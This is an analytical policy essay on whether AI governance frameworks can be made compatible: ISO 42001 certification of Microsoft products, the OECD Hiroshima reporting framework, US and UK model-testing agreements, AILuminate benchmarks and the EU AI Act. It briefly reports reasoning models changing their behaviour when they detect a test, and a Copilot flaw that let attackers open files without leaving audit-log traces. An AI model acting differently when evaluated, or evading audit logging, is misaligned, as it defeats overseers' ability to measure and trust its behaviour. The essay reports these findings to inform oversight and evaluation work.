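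The crosswalk does not show how much two items overlap. It also contains clerical errors. For example, it labels item B.3.2 "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other. NIST is also revising the framework, so some rows may soon be out of date. A compliance officer can still use the crosswalk to find existing records that might be relevant, but then has to read both requirements to see whether those records are enough.

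### Certificates and reusable evidence

Microsoft has also paid for outside checks against ISO 42001. Bell (2025) announced the first certifications, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, in March 2025 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. By September 2026, the company's list of certified products also included Microsoft Foundry, Security Copilot, Copilot Studio, GitHub Copilot, Copilot Health and two versions of Dragon Copilot, a healthcare product.

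According to Microsoft, a "single, converged audit framework" now covers these products. The company does not explain how the framework works. It presumably saves effort because an auditor who has examined the company's AI policy, training and incident procedures does not need to do so again for each product, though each product still has its own risks to assess. The certifications are good evidence that one programme can cover many products, but weaker evidence that it can satisfy many frameworks, because they are all for the same standard.

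A scheme run by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, comes closer to what Crampton has in mind. Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, reported that Microsoft 365 had earned a certification that combines an ISO 42001 certificate with questionnaires about the company's controls. CSA checks the questionnaires for completeness and clarity and publishes them in a registry. The scheme therefore reuses the ISO audit result and asks for additional evidence. However, no government is involved, and a private scheme can accept another body's certificate far more easily than a regulator can.

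Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says customers may also use Copilot's certificate in their own compliance assessments. They must still engage an assessor to examine their own controls and how they have set up the product.

Microsoft hopes to extend this kind of reuse through the Appia Foundation, which it joined as a founding member. Appia, an initiative of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared technology projects, aims to find gaps in AI assurance, the ways organisations show that their systems are trustworthy. It also aims to make standards, compliance checks and forms of evidence more consistent. Microsoft presents it alongside a related MLCommons programme that aims to supply "reusable evidence" from benchmark tests, with clear definitions of what each test covers and labels for reliability. If the two efforts succeed, a bank and a hospital could rely on the same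 test results from a supplier. Microsoft describes the aims of both but gives no example of a regulator or buyer accepting such evidence in place of its own checks.

### What an audit of processes can miss

Copilot's 2026 recertification found no nonconformities and no points for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. The auditor evaluated the management system, including governance, risk assessment, human oversight and supplier management, so the result does not guarantee that the product will always behave as intended.

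In one example from Microsoft's 2026 report, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the Unified Audit Logs, the central record of what users and administrators do across Microsoft 365. ISO 42001 has an item on recording event logs, so an auditor might well examine this subject. But an auditor who reads the logging procedure and samples entries may not notice that the software failed to write one. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs from another system, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. Its processes deserve some credit for that response, although the researchers found the flaw by testing the product itself.

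Between Copilot's first certificate and its renewal, Microsoft also changed the models it runs on. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* describes a move from relying mainly on OpenAI's technology to using several models, including Anthropic's Claude. Certifying a process has an advantage here, because a sound procedure for assessing suppliers still applies when the models change, whereas test results for the old models would be little help in judging the new ones. But a customer cannot tell from the renewed certificate whether Copilot's answers became more or less reliable.

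Direct tests of behaviour can also lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Microsoft's researchers found this problem with common red-teaming measures and with tests in which one AI system grades another. They also found that reasoning models change their behaviour when they detect a test. A buyer would therefore want both kinds of evidence, and enough detail about the tests to judge them.

Microsoft publishes some evidence about how its AI systems behave, but its case studies give few numbers. Microsoft says Cowork's evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other risks, but does not say how much higher or compared with what. For MAI-Image-2, an image-generation model, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images and judged "a very small number" potentially harmful, where a count would have been more useful.

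### What outsiders cannot check

Microsoft does not appear to have published the text of the new Standard. The latest public version dates from June 2022. The company's web summary, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, describes the new structure without reproducing the requirements, and Microsoft's *Principles and approach* refers to the Standard only in general terms.

Microsoft also does not appear to have published a clause-by-clause mapping from the new Standard to the NIST framework or ISO 42001. In the nearest equivalent, a document Vaiti mentions, Microsoft explains how its practices meet each Annex A control for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The document covers one product and dates from the year before Microsoft announced the new Standard.

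In the inventory example, this means outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft must record every AI system or only some of them, what each entry must contain, or who keeps it up to date. They also cannot tell which 2022 requirements survived. Microsoft may have tightened or dropped the rules on performance differences between groups and on yearly impact assessments.

Auditors can see more than the public can, and Microsoft makes certificates and audit reports available through its Service Trust Portal. But an ISO 42001 audit tests the company against ISO 42001, so it does not show that the internal Standard also matches the NIST framework. A regulator deciding whether to accept Microsoft's existing records would need to compare the internal requirement behind them with its own rule. Microsoft could allow that by publishing the new requirements, as it did with the earlier ones in 2022, along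 with a mapping. It would not have to reveal source code or customer data to do so.

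## Whether US, EU, UK and G7 rules can be made compatible

Publishing the new Standard would help only if regulators accepted the records Microsoft keeps under it. The US, EU, UK and G7 have several arrangements that could lead regulators to accept them, ranging from a voluntary questionnaire to a law backed by fines.

| Instrument | Force | What countries share | What each jurisdiction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
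| Hiroshima code and reporting framework | Voluntary | Eleven actions and a common set of questions | All lawmaking and enforcement |
| CAISI and AISI testing agreements | Voluntary | Some research aims and good practice | Its own tests, results and response |
| AILuminate benchmarks | Voluntary | Test prompts and a grading method | The decision on what result is good enough |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, mostly from December 2027 | One set of duties and standards across the EU | Outside the EU, everything |
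| EU general-purpose AI code | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | A type of safety document that other jurisdictions also request | Thresholds, deadlines and penalties |

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 governments agreed the Hiroshima code in October 2023, during Japan's presidency. It sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. For example, they should test a model for serious risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and publish what the model can and cannot do. They should also help develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate, which is much of what Crampton asks for.

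In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor how organisations applied its AI code of conduct, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it in February 2025. Organisations all answer the same questions on subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, and the OECD publishes the answers. Microsoft filed a report in 2025, having pledged to join the first round along with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

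Shared reporting is the easiest kind of interoperability to achieve. A company describes its practices once for officials in Tokyo, Ottawa and Rome to read, but none of them has to accept that description in place of their own paperwork. According to CADE, the OECD stresses that listing an organisation does not mean endorsing or certifying it, so readers mostly have to rely on the company's own account.

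Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. It separates model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). It also covers agents and lets organisations cite tools from an OECD catalogue. The OECD lists 55 organisations that have pledged to use it, including Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School. The separation by role was badly needed, because a regulator would learn very little from comparing a school's answers with OpenAI's.

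Participation is less impressive than the number of pledges suggests. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the US policy centre CAIDP, still counted 25 organisations in May 2026. CADE names ten major companies that pledged to join the first round. Three of them, Google, Anthropic and NTT, were missing from the new list when the OECD published it, though they may have reported since, because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

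The OECD (2026) expects comparable reports to foster trust and spread good practice. A company asked how it handles incidents might notice that it has no proper procedure, and customers could press a supplier whose answers are vaguer than a competitor's. But the reports alone cannot show that reporting changes what companies do. Organisations that volunteer to report may already be more careful than others, and a well-written answer may describe a practice that staff rarely follow.

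The Hiroshima code can influence European rules indirectly, because the AI Act instructs the EU's AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice. However, filing a Hiroshima report does not fulfil any duty under the Act. A government could change that by accepting the relevant answers as part of a legal filing, but neither of the OECD's announcements of version 2.0 mentions a government doing so.

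### American and British testing

On 5 May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced the company's agreements with CAISI and AISI, the US and UK government bodies that test advanced AI models. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* attributes the announcement's wording to Crampton.

CAISI, which is part of NIST, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI tests models before the public can use them and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see what a model could do if someone got around its protections. Officials from across the US government may take part, and the agreements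 allow testing in classified settings.

Microsoft and NIST will also research adversarial assessments, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They plan to develop datasets and procedures that make these tests easier to repeat. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft mentions a related project with CAISI to detect techniques that compromise AI agents' workflows.

The British research has a different emphasis. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, tests of whether safeguards work, and research on how conversational AI interacts with people in sensitive contexts. The American plans don't include this last subject, which might cover someone asking a chatbot for emotional support. The two programmes overlap most on safeguards, where a test developed in one country could be useful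 in the other.

None of the three announcements commits either government to accept the other's evaluation results. Acceptance would currently have little legal effect, because the agreements do not lead to a licence and, according to NIST, support "voluntary product improvements". If British officials trusted a CAISI evaluation, AISI could avoid repeating it, but Microsoft would have no American approval for Britain to recognise. Microsoft's proposal for aviation-style recognition of approvals would therefore need new law in both countries.

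In late 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes, the two bodies jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Joint testing is a promising alternative to mutual acceptance because each government can watch the work instead of having to trust a finished report.

Sharing results is harder when evaluators work in classified settings. NIST also says the agreements help the US government understand "the state of international AI competition", which gives it a reason to withhold some findings. Methods are easier to share. The British technology ministry, DSIT, says in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) that AISI shares best practice through bilateral partnerships and an international network for AI measurement. Microsoft supports the same network. Sharing methods could reduce differences in how governments test, even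 if each insists on running its own tests.

### A common benchmark

A public benchmark avoids secrecy, since anyone can compare the published scores. Microsoft gives the example of AILuminate, a family of tests from MLCommons. The original version sends prompts to a chatbot in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and self-harm, and measures how often the chatbot gives an unsafe answer. Most of the grades depend on how that rate compares with a reference system's.

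In February 2026, Microsoft announced work with institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore to extend the tests to more languages, cultures and kinds of media. An AILuminate working group represents six locales. Only Japan among the four partner countries belongs to the G7, so the project is more relevant to measuring across languages than to reconciling American and European rules.

MLCommons needs to do more than translate its prompts, because evaluators in different countries could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was unsafe. For example, denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but generally lawful speech in the US. MLCommons could handle this by keeping a common core of prompts and adding local ones, but total scores would then be less comparable.

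A relative grade also doesn't establish whether a system is legally acceptable. If the reference system answers 4% of prompts unsafely and a new chatbot answers 1% unsafely, the new chatbot earns a better grade, but a health regulator might still consider 1% far too high.

### The AI Act and the wait for standards

The EU is the hardest test of Crampton's argument. Its AI Act is binding and relies on harmonised standards to turn broad duties into technical instructions. If international standards could serve this purpose, a company could prepare one set of evidence for the EU and everywhere else.

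So far the standards have been late. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the EU then amended the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union, states that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because standards were delayed and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures the Act requires. The duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Those for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028.

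The amendment moved the dates but kept the main duties on risk management, data and human oversight. The delay still shows a risk of building regulation on standards, because a legislature that leaves the details to committees may be unable to apply its own law on time.

The European standards bodies published the first relevant standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer route to showing compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows the standard therefore gains a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers.

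EN 18286 covers only part of what the EU AI Act requires. It deals with quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements, but the Act also sets rules for the AI system itself. CEN-CENELEC presents EN 18286 as one of the first in a larger set of standards that will include risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

### Whether ISO 42001 is enough for Europe

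An ISO 42001 certificate does not by itself satisfy Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which lists 13 elements that a provider's quality management system must include. Some resemble ISO 42001 requirements, such as record-keeping, resource management and assigning responsibility. Others relate to obligations under the Act, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, a system for monitoring products after sale and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

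The two documents also have different purposes. ISO 42001 lets the organisation set its own limits on risk, whereas Article 17 requires the provider to make sure that each high-risk system complies with the law. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith calls the draft EN 18286 a "home-grown" European standard and explains that quality in this context means compliance.

For the applicant-ranking tool, the company could reuse its staff training records, internal audits and much of its documentation. It would have to add a plan for monitoring the tool once employers were using it, name someone to report serious incidents, and check its risk limits against the Act. The law does not require it to buy a certificate for any of this, and providers of recruitment software can generally do the conformity assessment themselves.

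This result partly supports Crampton's argument. A company with a good ISO 42001 programme starts much closer to compliance than one with no programme, but Europe still wrote its own standard for the legal duty. An American company that sells in the EU must therefore either follow that standard too or show in some other way that its existing system meets Article 17. If other countries later accept EN 18286, the extra work could also be useful outside Europe, although the shared standard would then be a European one.

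The citation also makes the earlier complaints about who sits on standards committees more pressing, because the AI Act gives the committees' choices legal weight. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency about how the European standards bodies develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, European Ombudsman, 2026). Publishing who proposed which changes would let outsiders check whether companies had weakened a requirement they would later have to follow.

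### The code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

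A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties until harmonised standards are available. Microsoft has signed it. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. Microsoft's general-purpose models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, fall under the Act's rules if the company places them on the EU market.

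The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on AI models since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The OECD, by contrast, cannot compel anyone to answer such questions.

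Interoperability looks most achievable in the rules for frontier AI. Under the EU code, providers of the most capable models write a framework that explains how they identify serious risks and when they will add safeguards. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a similar document and explain how they incorporate national and international standards. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers many of the same practices. A company like Microsoft, which already has a Frontier Governance Framework, can reasonably draw on one text for all three.

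A company would still need to adapt its framework for each jurisdiction. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. In Europe, the company gives its framework to the AI Office, which can ask for more, while California requires the company to publish it. Test results from CAISI or AISI could support the company's claims in either place, but neither body's agreement obliges the AI Office to accept them, and the AI Office may never receive findings from classified tests.

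### Sovereignty and the value of different rules

Some governments may not want closer alignment. Crampton addressed this in a July 2026 Euronews interview, *'AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone,' says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). In *Microsoft's AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI*, Allen (2026) reports that she defined sovereignty as control rather than isolation. In her view, countries should use the best global technology, adapt it to their own laws, languages and values, and keep control over how people deploy and govern it. She also warned that the digital divide between richer and poorer countries could become a wider AI divide.

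Her definition fits regulatory interoperability well and is also convenient for Microsoft. Allen calls it a "clever position", since it lets the company tell governments they can buy its products without giving up sovereignty.

Those who defend differences between jurisdictions' rules argue that some reflect different values and would remain even with better technical agreement. The AI Act, for example, bans most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. An international committee could agree on how to measure such a system's accuracy, but the EU would still prohibit an accurate one. Crampton's approach can accommodate such differences as long as shared standards cover only measurement. It becomes harder to defend if companies later cite a shared standard as a reason to lift the ban.

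Different rules can also give a government bargaining power, so even a government that favours international rules may want to negotiate from its own law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because maintaining separate versions of a product costs more. If the EU accepted foreign evidence too readily, it would lose some of that influence and have less to offer in negotiations. Uuk reports that the EU was considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections, while civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act.

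Compatible rules do little to address the separate concern of dependence on foreign suppliers. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. Even excellent French rules for an AI service could not prevent an American court from issuing an order to the service's supplier. Local data centres, encryption keys held by the customer and alternative suppliers would reduce that risk more than a common standard would.

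The argument from bargaining power also works mainly for large markets. A company will usually adapt its product for the EU, but it may delay or skip a small country with unusual requirements. Such a country has more to gain from reusing evidence prepared for others, but less influence over what that evidence covers. Its regulators may receive thorough test results for English and none for the languages most of its citizens speak.
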